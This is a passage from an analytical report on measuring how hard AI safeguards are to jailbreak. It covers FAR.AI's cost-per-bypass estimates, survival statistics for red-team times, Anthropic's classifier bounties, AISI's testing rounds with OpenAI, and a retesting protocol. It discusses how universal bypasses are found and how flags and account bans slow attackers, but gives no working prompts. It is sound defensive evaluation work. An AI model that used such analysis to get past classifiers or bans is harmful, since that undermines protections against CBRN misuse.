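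The random search found 63 universal bypasses for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of bypasses found to get its best-known figures, $58 and $278 per bypass, which imply total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. Neither search found a universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An average of this kind can mislead, because an attacker needs only one bypass and many of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. An appendix to *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore estimates what an attacker would expect to spend to find one. The imagined attacker works through the combinations in random order. Each gets FAR.AI's cheap eight-question trial, and any that passes goes on to a full test of 103 questions. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes both. With simpler symbols than FAR.AI's, the formula is

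expected cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

- *c* is the average price of one query.
- *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the cheap trial, so the square brackets give the expected number of queries per combination.
- *V* is the number of combinations, and *W* is the sum of their individual chances of passing both tests. Dividing one by the other gives the expected number of combinations the attacker has to try.
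- *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations have no components in common beyond those that every combination shares, and it rises as they become more alike.

This example uses invented values: $0.05 per query, a 20% chance of passing the trial, 1,000 combinations, *W* = 25 and *R* = 2. The attacker uses 27 queries on each combination. The correction raises the number of combinations searched from 40 to 80, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 27 × 80 = $108.

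The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. FAR.AI wanted an 80% chance of accepting a method that works on 85% of questions, but no more than a 5% chance of accepting one that works on exactly 75%, its threshold for a universal bypass. Distinguishing such similar methods takes many queries, so skipping the cheap trial would raise the expected cost of a chemistry bypass for Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719.

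| Model | Average spent per bypass | Chemistry | Biology | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

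The last five columns give the expected cost of finding one bypass, which can differ greatly from the average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, but the expected cost is $206. The announcement also describes a spread of more than a hundredfold between the models, but it compares $58 with $14,000, and those figures were calculated in different ways. When expected costs are used for both, the strongest models' cost of at least $14,200 is 139 times Grok 4.5's in chemistry but only 69 times in cyber. The true gaps could be larger because $14,200 is a lower limit.

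FAR.AI obtains that limit by setting *W* to about 3 when no combination succeeds. It concludes with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal bypass, if one exists. This conclusion is too strong because the formula gives an average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 39% of attackers would succeed before spending half of it. The same limit applies to every model and domain without a success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards are stronger than Grok 4.5's.

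The dollar amounts depend heavily on FAR.AI's choices. When it varied the size and strictness of the cheap trial, the median cost across domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. If a developer halves what it charges per query, its model also becomes half as expensive to break, even if its safeguards stay the same.

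Combinations that an expert red-teamer made by hand worked much more often than random ones. They produced 385 universal bypasses for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI describes this as roughly ten times as many as the random search found, even though the expert's set was half the size. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% in the random search to 77% for Grok 4.5, a factor of 12, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a factor of 26. The red-teamer had not adapted the set to any particular model, so a set tailored to one model might have done better still.

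The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two approaches' success rates were strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random search may therefore be a low-effort way to find where safeguards are weak, even though it underestimates how easily an expert could get past them.

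The cost formula doesn't include the red-teamer's working time or the cost of building the software. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, one hour of an expert's work would cost more than FAR.AI's average spending on a Grok 4.5 bypass. The announcement says that someone could find some of the components in about 15 minutes with a search engine, but combining and testing them without FAR.AI's software would take longer. The formula also leaves out account bans. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and an attacker who sent even a small fraction of that number might be banned before finding anything.

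Comparing Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 shows why a single price per model is not enough. The biology bypasses disappeared in the newer model, but the random search found more universal bypasses overall. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that the safeguards had become worse and miss the improvement in biology. The announcement also obscures this by saying that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", although neither search found a universal biology bypass for that model.

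Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to some questions without any bypass. FAR.AI asked it each question ten times in plain form. In the more technical of two question sets, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 7 of the 36 radiological and nuclear questions, but to only one of the 36 biology questions. A timed test that included those seven would record almost no time for them.

The most important omission is attacks that adapt to the model's responses. All of FAR.AI's attacks are static. The software can send a follow-up message, but its wording is fixed in advance, whatever the model answers. Human testers spend much of their time adjusting to refusals. Some automated attacks also adjust, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026. FAR.AI left these for a later edition because they are often more complex and expensive. A search that included them might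 find a bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost that can't be estimated from FAR.AI's figures.

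## Estimating from successes and failed attempts

Most tests of strong safeguards end with some or all testers still without a bypass. Their attempts are censored, meaning the organisers know that each tester would have needed more time but not how much more. Leaving these attempts out of the estimate makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

### Eight testers with 40 hours each

In a hypothetical test, eight testers attack the same system separately, with a limit of 40 hours each. Four find a universal bypass, after 6, 11, 19 and 33 hours, and the other four reach the limit without finding one.

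The successful testers took 17 hours on average. This average could not have exceeded 40 hours, however strong the safeguards were, because it excludes anyone who needed longer. Counting the four failures as 40 hours each raises the average to 29 hours, which is still too low because all four would have needed more than 40.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, common in medical research, uses the failed attempts without guessing when they would have succeeded. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to a problem-solving program that the researchers stopped at a time limit, so for some problems they knew only that the program was still running at that point. For each success, the method calculates the share of people still working who did not succeed at that moment, then multiplies these shares together.

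| Hours worked | Testers still working | Calculation | Share without a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 11 | 7 | 87.5% × 6/7 | 75% |
| 19 | 6 | 75% × 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 33 | 5 | 62.5% × 4/5 | 50% |

The median time is therefore 33 hours, by which point half the testers have succeeded. The method gives no estimates beyond 40 hours.

A simple count would have given the same answer here, because everyone who failed worked the full 40 hours. The method is more useful when unsuccessful testers stop at different times. If one of the four had left after 15 hours, five people would have been working at 19 hours and four at 33, so the final share would have been 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 45%.

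This calculation assumes that the person who left was as likely to succeed later as those who stayed. That is reasonable if she left because of illness, but not if she had run out of ideas. Organisers can check how much the assumption matters by calculating both extremes. The share without a bypass at 33 hours is 50% if she would never have succeeded, and 37.5% if she would have succeeded soon after leaving. Organisers should also record why each person stopped.

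A constant-rate model goes further and assumes that a tester has the same chance of success in every hour, however long they have already worked. The estimated mean time is then the total hours worked divided by the number of successes:

(6 + 11 + 19 + 33 + 4 × 40) / 4 = 229 / 4 ≈ 57 hours

The model can estimate times beyond the 40-hour limit, but only by assuming that the hundredth hour of work is like the tenth. Its median estimate is about 40 hours, compared with 33 from the Kaplan–Meier method.

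With eight testers, both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 22 to 210 hours, and the interval for the Kaplan–Meier median runs from 6 to more than 40 hours.

### Reporting only the fastest tester

If all eight testers began at once, the first success came after 6 calendar hours and 48 person-hours of work. Reporting only the calendar time would leave out most of that work.

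The fastest time also depends on how many people take part. If testers succeed at a constant rate, with a mean time of 57 hours, the first success comes after an average of about 7 hours with eight testers and about 34 minutes with 100. Few people could develop a new bypass in 34 minutes, since they first have to learn how the system behaves, so assuming a constant rate exaggerates the effect of a large group. But a larger group will still tend to get its first success sooner against the same safeguards.

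Readers who know the size of the group can partly correct for this. If eight people work for six hours each and one succeeds, the estimated mean is 48 hours, close to the 57 from the full data. But an estimate from a single success is extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 1,900 hours. Readers can't make this correction if the organisers don't disclose the number of testers.

The same problem affects one of the measures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The paper calls a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The fastest discovery of such a vulnerability took 30 hours for the newest version, longer than for any of the other three, and the paper presents this as a sign of the newest version's strength.

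But testers found only one such vulnerability in the newest version and 13 in the oldest. The shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be well below a single discovery time, even if both versions are equally hard to break. If discoveries came at a constant rate and each took 33 hours on average, the shortest of 13 times would average about two and a half hours. According to an appendix, this measure depends strongly on the amount of testing, so the paper mainly uses the number of discoveries per query.

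### Estimating hours from usage logs

All these calculations require the total hours worked, including hours worked by people who failed. Anthropic had no time sheets for its bug bounty, so Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from records of participants' requests.

They divided time into equal buckets and counted a participant as active in any bucket in which the participant sent at least one request. They then multiplied the number of active buckets by the bucket length to get the hours worked.

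The result depends heavily on the length of the buckets. Suppose a participant sends requests at 10:02, 10:07, 10:50 and 11:40. Five-minute buckets give 20 minutes of work, half-hour buckets give 90 minutes, and one-hour buckets give two hours. Short buckets leave out the time people spend thinking between requests, and long ones can include breaks.

Sharma and colleagues chose the bucket length using a survey from midway through the programme, in which 69 participants reported how many hours they had worked. They picked the length that brought the total hours estimated from these participants' logs closest to the total the participants had reported, then applied it to everyone.

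They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 69 responses at random from the original 69, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then refitted the bucket length and recalculated the total. Repeating this 100,000 times gave a range of possible totals.

They also tested whether that range was wide enough. In each of 1,000 trials, they fitted the bucket length to 45 of the respondents and used it to predict the hours of the other 24. A range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time normally leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of bootstrap results. To reach 90% in these trials, the researchers could leave out only about 0.05% at each end. The ordinary bootstrap would therefore have made the published interval much too narrow.

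The final estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is close to the lower end of that interval.

The interval does not cover errors that most respondents share. If people tend to overstate their hours, the trials would not reveal it, because the 24 responses used for checking would also be too high. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high for this reason. They paid $50 per response and told participants that payment did not depend on the hours they reported. This removes one motive for exaggeration but does not help people remember accurately. If everyone overstated their hours by a quarter, the true total would be about 3,800.

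Automated requests could also have inflated the total, since a program can keep sending them when no one is working. When the researchers excluded API requests sent much faster than anyone had typed them by hand, the estimate changed by less than 150 hours. This suggests that fast programs had little effect on the estimate, but the check could have missed programs that sent requests as slowly as a person would.

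*Constitutional Classifiers++* used the same general method but with five-minute buckets, so its total of 1,736 hours for the newest version is not directly comparable with the 4,720 hours. The testers sent that version about 198,000 requests, or roughly 114 per estimated hour. Few people could write that many by hand, so software probably sent a large share of them.

### What zero successes can show

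No participant in Anthropic's programme found a universal bypass. With a constant rate, the hours worked then set a lower limit on the mean time to find one. If the mean is *m*, the chance of no success in *T* hours of work is

*P*(no success) = e^(−*T*/*m*)

This chance falls to 5% when *T*/*m* is about 3, so the 95% lower limit on the mean is *T*/3. If *T* is 4,720 hours, the limit is about 1,570 hours. The lowest and highest estimates of the hours worked give limits of about 1,080 and 2,470 hours. FAR.AI used the same rule to get its $14,200 lower limit.

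The data give no upper limit, because they are also consistent with there being no universal bypass. The lower limit applies only to the standard that produced no successes. If seven answers out of ten counted as a pass, the programme would have nine successes, or about one per 520 hours of work.

The 1,570-hour figure can be misleading even for the stricter standard. The programme had about 183 active participants, who worked an average of about 26 hours each. The constant-rate model treats their work as equivalent to one person working 4,720 hours, but the two differ greatly if people need a long time to understand a system before they can break it.

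Suppose every participant needed 60 hours to find a universal bypass but stopped after 26. The programme would have recorded no successes, and the calculation would have given a lower limit of 1,570 hours, about 26 times the true figure. Adding another thousand people for 26 hours each would have raised the limit further, even though none of them would have found a bypass either.

A claim about people is safer than a claim about hours. With no successes among 183 participants, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who would succeed with a similar amount of work is about 1.6% (3/183). This limit does not assume a constant success rate per hour, but "a similar amount of work" is vague when some participants may have spent an afternoon and others several weeks. Organisers could make the claim more precise by publishing how many people worked for at least 10, 50 and 100 hours.

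The programme shows little about what one expert could do in 200 hours. If the mean time to success is at least 1,570 hours and the rate of success is constant over time, the chance of success within 200 hours is at most 12%. But if few participants worked that long, the 12% depends almost entirely on the assumption of a constant rate.

Later results suggest that long, skilled attacks can succeed where a crowd fails. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the only universal bypass of one version took 100 hours to find. Bounty participants found no universal bypass of another version that matched the detail of an unprotected model's answers, but experts outside the bounty did find universal bypasses of it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Neither version was the system in the 3,000-hour test, but a later public test of Anthropic's classifiers also produced a universal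 bypass.

### The uncertainty of a ratio

AISI's timings of ten minutes and more than seven hours differ by a factor of about 42. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". But single timings can differ greatly by chance, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

Under the constant-rate model, if two systems have the same mean time, the chance that the second timing is at least *r* times the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 39, that is one in 40, or 2.5%, and the chance that the first is at least 39 times the second is the same. The observed ratio will therefore be within a factor of 39 of the true ratio 95% of the time. Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of 42 by 39 gives a rough 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1,640.

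The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but two timings are too few to tell how much harder. Smaller ratios are even weaker evidence. Davies reported a tenfold gap between different developers' models. For that gap, the same calculation gives an interval from about 0.3 to 390, so the model with the longer time could be the easier one to break.

The calculation assumes that one tester attacked each system, that the two testers were similarly skilled, and that AISI reported each tester's time. If AISI reported only the fastest of several testers' times for either system, the interval would be wrong.

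The constant-rate model may also exaggerate how much one expert's times vary. Statisticians often assume instead that the logarithms of such times follow a bell curve. If they do, and about two thirds of the times fall within a factor of two of that expert's typical time, the interval for AISI's ratio becomes 6 to 290, which would be strong evidence of improvement. Choosing between the two models would require repeated timings of the same system by comparable testers, and no such data for CBRN safeguards appear to be public.

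More successes would make the estimate more precise under either model. With five successes on each system and the same 42-fold difference in mean times, the constant-rate interval would narrow to between 11 and 156.

Small counts of discoveries have the same weakness. The table shows the results for the four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The 95% intervals assume that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate per query.

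| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

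The paper describes the production version as the most robust of the four. The oldest version's discovery rate was 3.7 times as high, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 160, so the data are compatible with no improvement. If one participant reported several variations on the same idea, the discoveries were not independent and the uncertainty is even greater.

The counts may also understate the improvement, because Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 for the last two versions and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. It also replaced four of the eight target questions, which could have made the task easier or harder.

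A team planning its own comparison can estimate beforehand how many successes it will need. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes the log-rank test, which checks whether two groups' survival curves differ. If one system's success rate per hour is *k* times the other's, and equal numbers of testers attack each, the total number of successes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

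31 / (ln *k*)²

Detecting a twofold difference takes about 65 successes, a threefold difference 26, and a tenfold difference 6, although the formula is unreliable for numbers that small. Adding testers helps only if some of them succeed. Comparing two strong systems may therefore require longer time limits or a less demanding standard of success, such as answers to half the questions.

### When testers differ or learn

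The constant-rate model can fail in two opposite ways. When testers differ in skill, the best succeed early and the remaining group becomes weaker, so the success rate falls over time. When testers learn as they work, each person's chance of success rises.

In a hypothetical group of 100 testers, 50 skilled people take 10 hours on average and 50 less skilled people take 200. After 40 hours, about 49 of the skilled testers and nine of the less skilled testers have succeeded. Dividing everyone's total hours by the number of successes gives an estimated mean of 40 hours, which is far from either group's average.

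The model would then predict that about 64% of the remaining testers will succeed in the next 40 hours. The true figure is about 20%, because nearly everyone left belongs to the less skilled group. If the organisers know each tester's experience, they can estimate the two groups separately and avoid this error.

Learning has the opposite effect. A tester who has spent 30 hours finding out which layer blocks which requests may be much more likely to succeed in the next hour than a newcomer. A 40-hour test would then overestimate the time a persistent attacker needs. Both effects can occur in the same test and partly cancel out, so a steady success rate across the group does not prove that each person's rate is steady.

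Testers who share what they learn also give the organisers less information than the same number working alone. If 20 testers try one person's idea and it fails, the result is closer to one failed attempt than to 20, and if it works, the 20 successes may represent only one discovery. The organisers can record who came up with each method and report the number of independent discoveries alongside the total number of successes.

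### Survival analysis of automated attacks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to attacks on language models, but the two studies described here did not measure human working time or CBRN safeguards.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, on 176 harmful requests built from 44 scenarios. For each request, an automated attacker made a plan and pursued it for up to ten turns of conversation. If the plan failed, the attacker tried another, up to ten plans in total. The study measured time as the number of plans tried and counted a request as censored if all ten failed.

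The study scores each model by how many attacks succeed and how early they do. The score is the sum of the shares of requests broken by the end of each plan, from the first to the tenth. Suppose attackers eventually break 60% of requests on each of two models. Their success rates are equal, but a model scores 6 if every success comes on the first plan and 0.6 if every success comes on the tenth.

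The equivalent for human testers is the average amount of time a tester has a bypass before the time limit is reached. In the test with eight testers, it is 11.4 hours out of 40. It is suited to comparing systems tested with the same time limit, because it doesn't require assuming what would have happened after the test ended.

Talokar and colleagues also estimated whether the attack's language changed the success rate per plan. They compared languages within each scenario so that differences in scenario difficulty would not distort the result. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash in Urdu succeeded at 1.18 to 2.08 times the English rate (95% interval), and attacks on Qwen3-Next in Telugu at 0.44 to 0.74 times the English rate. For GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English.

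A test with people could use the same design by having each tester attack two systems and comparing that tester's two times. Differences in skill between testers would then matter much less. The organisers would need to randomise the order, since people may apply what they learned from the first system to the second.

That analysis used a Cox model, which assumes that a factor such as language multiplies the success rate by the same amount throughout the test. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) found that this assumption can fail. When one of nine models answered a question correctly, they challenged the answer up to eight times. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that stayed correct for all eight rounds.

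The effects of several conversational features changed over the rounds, which violated the Cox model's assumption that effects stay constant. Models in which a feature multiplies the time to failure had an average prediction error of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. A claim that new safeguards make a bypass take three times as long has the same form as these models, but it is unknown whether human bypass times follow it.

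Li and colleagues also found that sudden changes of topic made a wrong answer more likely, while a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that the models adapt. But only conversations that last several rounds without a wrong answer can accumulate much change, and those may have had the easiest questions or the firmest answers from the start. The same mistake is possible with human testers. If nobody else breaks a system after the first 20 hours, it may seem to have become harder to attack, when in fact the most skilled testers have already succeeded and stopped.

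## Testing again after the defences change

A time-to-bypass belongs to one version of a system on one date, and it can be out of date within weeks of the test.

### Why a time goes out of date

After a repair, an earlier measurement usually underestimates how long a bypass would take, because an attacker can no longer use the method that testers found. How much time a repair adds depends on how broad it is. Testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, developed a universal bypass of an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it redesigned the system against that whole class of weakness instead of blocking the single method. Such a redesign should also stop similar methods, which a narrow patch might not.

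Publicity has the opposite effect. Once a method is public, the next attacker only has to copy it, as in AISI's ten-minute result.

Testers also get better with practice, which can hide an improvement in the defences. Anthropic still recommends long collaborations over single tests, partly because outside teams that know a system well can find more complex weaknesses.

A new main model can bring back old weaknesses even if the developer keeps the same safeguard design. The newest system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a probe that reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so a different model needs a newly trained probe with its own weaknesses. Old bypass methods may also become more useful, since Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less accuracy under a bypass. Each release could also introduce a deployment mistake like the one in Anthropic's bounty.

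### Four months of testing and repair at OpenAI

From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. The work covered ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 but was not tied to either launch.

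AISI's testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering in some cases, corrected how it enforced its policies in others, and trained some classifiers further. AISI also tested the product from end to end and found configuration faults that a test of the monitor alone could have missed. These faults let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

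OpenAI used AISI's universal bypasses of the monitor both to improve it and to measure the improvement. Reusing the attacks is a good way to check that known methods have stopped working, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor will handle new ones, because a monitor improved with a set of attacks should do well against that set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly warns about relying on synthetic tests alone and recommends regular attacks by people as well.

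By the end, universal bypasses of the full system required sophisticated techniques and raised many flags, and OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. AISI's post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the collaboration and its access but gives no results. Neither post says how many hours testers took or how many flags they raised in any round, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

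Other things besides the repairs also changed between rounds. AISI's testers knew the system better in August than in May, which should have made new bypasses quicker to find. But some of the testing used prototypes or had certain safeguards switched off, and the full system would have been harder to attack than those configurations even without OpenAI's repairs.

### When flags matter more than hours

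OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, so the testers' hours leave out the time a real attacker would spend replacing banned accounts. The table uses invented figures for two rounds of testing to show how much that can matter. It assumes the developer bans an account after every 20 flags and an attacker needs five hours to get a new one.

| | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 6 hours | 12 hours |
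| Flags | 20 | 400 |
| Accounts lost | 1 | 20 |
| Time spent replacing accounts | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| Total time | 11 hours | 112 hours |

Working time doubled between the rounds, but total time rose tenfold. If the developer checks identities, the attacker may never get a twentieth account, and then they could not complete the bypass however many hours they worked.

Flags are less of an obstacle to someone who copies a finished method. OpenAI reports that AISI raised many flags while developing its bypasses, but doesn't say how many the finished bypasses raised. A method that raised 400 flags during development might raise only two when someone else uses it. Organisers can measure this separately by running the finished method from a new account, with bans switched on, and counting the answers it gets before the account is banned.

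### Anthropic's classifiers through six versions

Anthropic has published more about successive versions of one defence than any other developer discussed here. Testers in its bug bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype without finding a universal bypass, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues then improved the training method, partly by giving the classifiers a much longer list of permitted subjects. A system trained this way, with the same rules about CBRN content, refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They also replayed a sample of requests from the bounty, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. Better training can therefore reduce both refusals and successful attacks. However, the participants had developed their attacks against the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the replay may not reflect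 what people could do if they targeted the improved system.

The public test came next, from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the newer classifiers. The test consisted of eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal bypass. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

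The five days are a poor measure of the system's strength. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so participants had less reason to work hard before then. They also had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have. The 3,700 hours are more informative because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, so the total applies to a single version. Anthropic says that in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the system during the week.

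The two tests can't establish that the prototype's much higher refusal rate made it harder to break. If universal bypasses were equally hard to find in both systems, and people found one in total, the chance of it turning up in the public test would be 3,700/(3,700 + 4,720), or about 44%. The tests also used different questions and grading.

The table adds the four versions from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A universal bypass here gets the model to answer every question in the test, although the required level of detail varied.

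| Version | Protected model | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% | None |
| Public test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reported as 0.38 points more than without classifiers | One, and one borderline |
| Later system with separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | Four |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | One |
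| Two such classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | None in the bounty, but experts outside it found some |
| Production version with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | None by January 2026 |

Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four bypasses in the third row and 100 hours to find the one in the fourth. This increase is weak evidence of progress because it is based on only five discoveries and the protected model also changed between versions. The rewards and half the questions changed too for the last two versions.

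Summaries of this history often leave unclear which version of the defences was tested. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that people found one universal bypass of the first generation, whereas the paper reports four for its own implementation of the first-generation design. Both counts may be correct for different systems, but readers can't check because "the first generation" doesn't specify which system is meant.

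The name Constitutional Classifiers++ has referred to two production systems. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, describes the system in the fifth row and reports no universal bypass in more than 560,000 queries. The January 2026 paper instead calls the version with the probe the production system, and discloses the experts' bypasses of the earlier one in a footnote. Quoting only the abstract would therefore make the earlier system look more secure than it was.

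The UK AI Security Institute reports that automated search has since produced universal bypasses of defences that had held up in long human tests. A long human time can still accurately record what people achieved with the tools they had, but it is no longer a safe lower limit on the time an attacker needs. It can also go out of date when better attack software appears, even if the system has not changed. Reports should therefore state which software testers used and whether it could adapt to the system's responses.

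### What robustness costs other users

A developer can lengthen bypass times by lowering the score at which a classifier blocks an exchange. This stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, and the classifier is no better at telling the two apart.

The fairest way to compare the two versions is to set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests and then measure how hard each is to bypass. *Constitutional Classifiers++* partly does this. For the first two of its four systems, the researchers set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the third, they applied the same limit to the second classifier alone.

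On Anthropic's own traffic, the production version still refused requests about 40% more often than the version before it (0.050% against 0.036%), so stricter blocking could explain part of its lower discovery rate. But the researchers measured the two refusal rates in different periods, so a change in what users were asking could also explain the difference between them.

Anthropic says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87% from the original system, which matches a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. These figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unprotected model, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new system flagged in a month of traffic. The fall from the 0.073% measured for the later first-generation system is only about a third.

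The 0.05% also includes any real attacks that the system correctly flagged. This is five requests in 10,000, so even a few attacks per 10,000 requests would make up much of it, and the true false-positive rate may be lower. To find out, a developer needs people to review a sample of the refused requests.

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Suppose one harmless request in 200 concerns chemistry, and all the wrongly refused requests are among these. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that the system refuses 10% of harmless chemistry requests. Reports should give a separate rate for people who work in the subjects the safeguards cover, since they are the legitimate users most likely to be refused.

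False positives also make bans less useful. With the prototype, an ordinary user who sent 100 requests could expect about 44 flags, so a rule that banned people after 20 would remove customers along with attackers. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the same user would expect one flag in 2,000 requests, and 20 flags would be good evidence of an attack. But the chemist in the example above would reach 20 flags after 200 harmless requests. The developer would have to review such accounts by hand or give approved scientists different rules.

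### How long repairs take

Time to repair runs from the moment testers report a bypass until a retest shows that it no longer works on the system people use. It matters because a system that is hard to break can still be exposed for long periods if repairs are slow. If attackers need an average of *F* days to find a new bypass after each repair, and each bypass then stays open for *R* days, the share of time that the system is exposed is

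*R* / (*F* + *R*)

If it takes 60 days to find a new bypass and three days to block it, someone has a working bypass about 5% of the time. If blocking it takes 30 days, the share rises to 33%. Both figures are too low if attackers keep their discoveries secret, because the repair time *R* then also includes the time before the developer learns of the bypass.

Few repair times are public. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack, which could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using, worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Repairs to CBRN safeguards may take longer, since retraining a classifier and checking what else it now blocks can be slower than correcting a fault in ordinary software. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces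 each reported bypass, mitigates it and tests again, but does not say how long this takes.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives a rough idea of how long a larger repair takes in cybersecurity. The US government imposed export controls three days after the model's release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, so the repair was ready within 18 days of the order. The 99% figure applies only to that method and does not measure how long a tester would need to find another.

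The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so programmers get more refusals. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same software flaws anyway, the new classifier added little security.

### A protocol for retesting

A retest should measure how much the defences have changed, separately from changes in the testers, the questions and the refusal rate. The following steps make that possible.

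1. Freeze the version. Record the main model, classifiers, thresholds, ban rules and date, and confirm that users receive the same configuration. If the developer has to make an urgent repair, end the test there and count later work as a test of a new version.
2. Replay the old methods before new attacks begin. Try exact copies first, then allow a fixed time for small changes, and report the two results separately. Include some methods that the developer did not use for training.
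3. Use fresh testers alongside returning ones, with the same access and time limit. Give some of the fresh testers the old version.
4. Keep some questions from the previous test and add new ones of similar difficulty. Report the two sets separately.
5. Measure false positives for both versions on the same sample of ordinary requests and on a sample of harmless questions from biologists or chemists.
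6. Record when testers reported each bypass, when the developer reproduced it, when the repair reached users, and when a retest confirmed that it worked.

The first step can fail for mundane reasons. After AISI found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because the version it had contained a configuration problem. The only measured time was therefore from before the updates.

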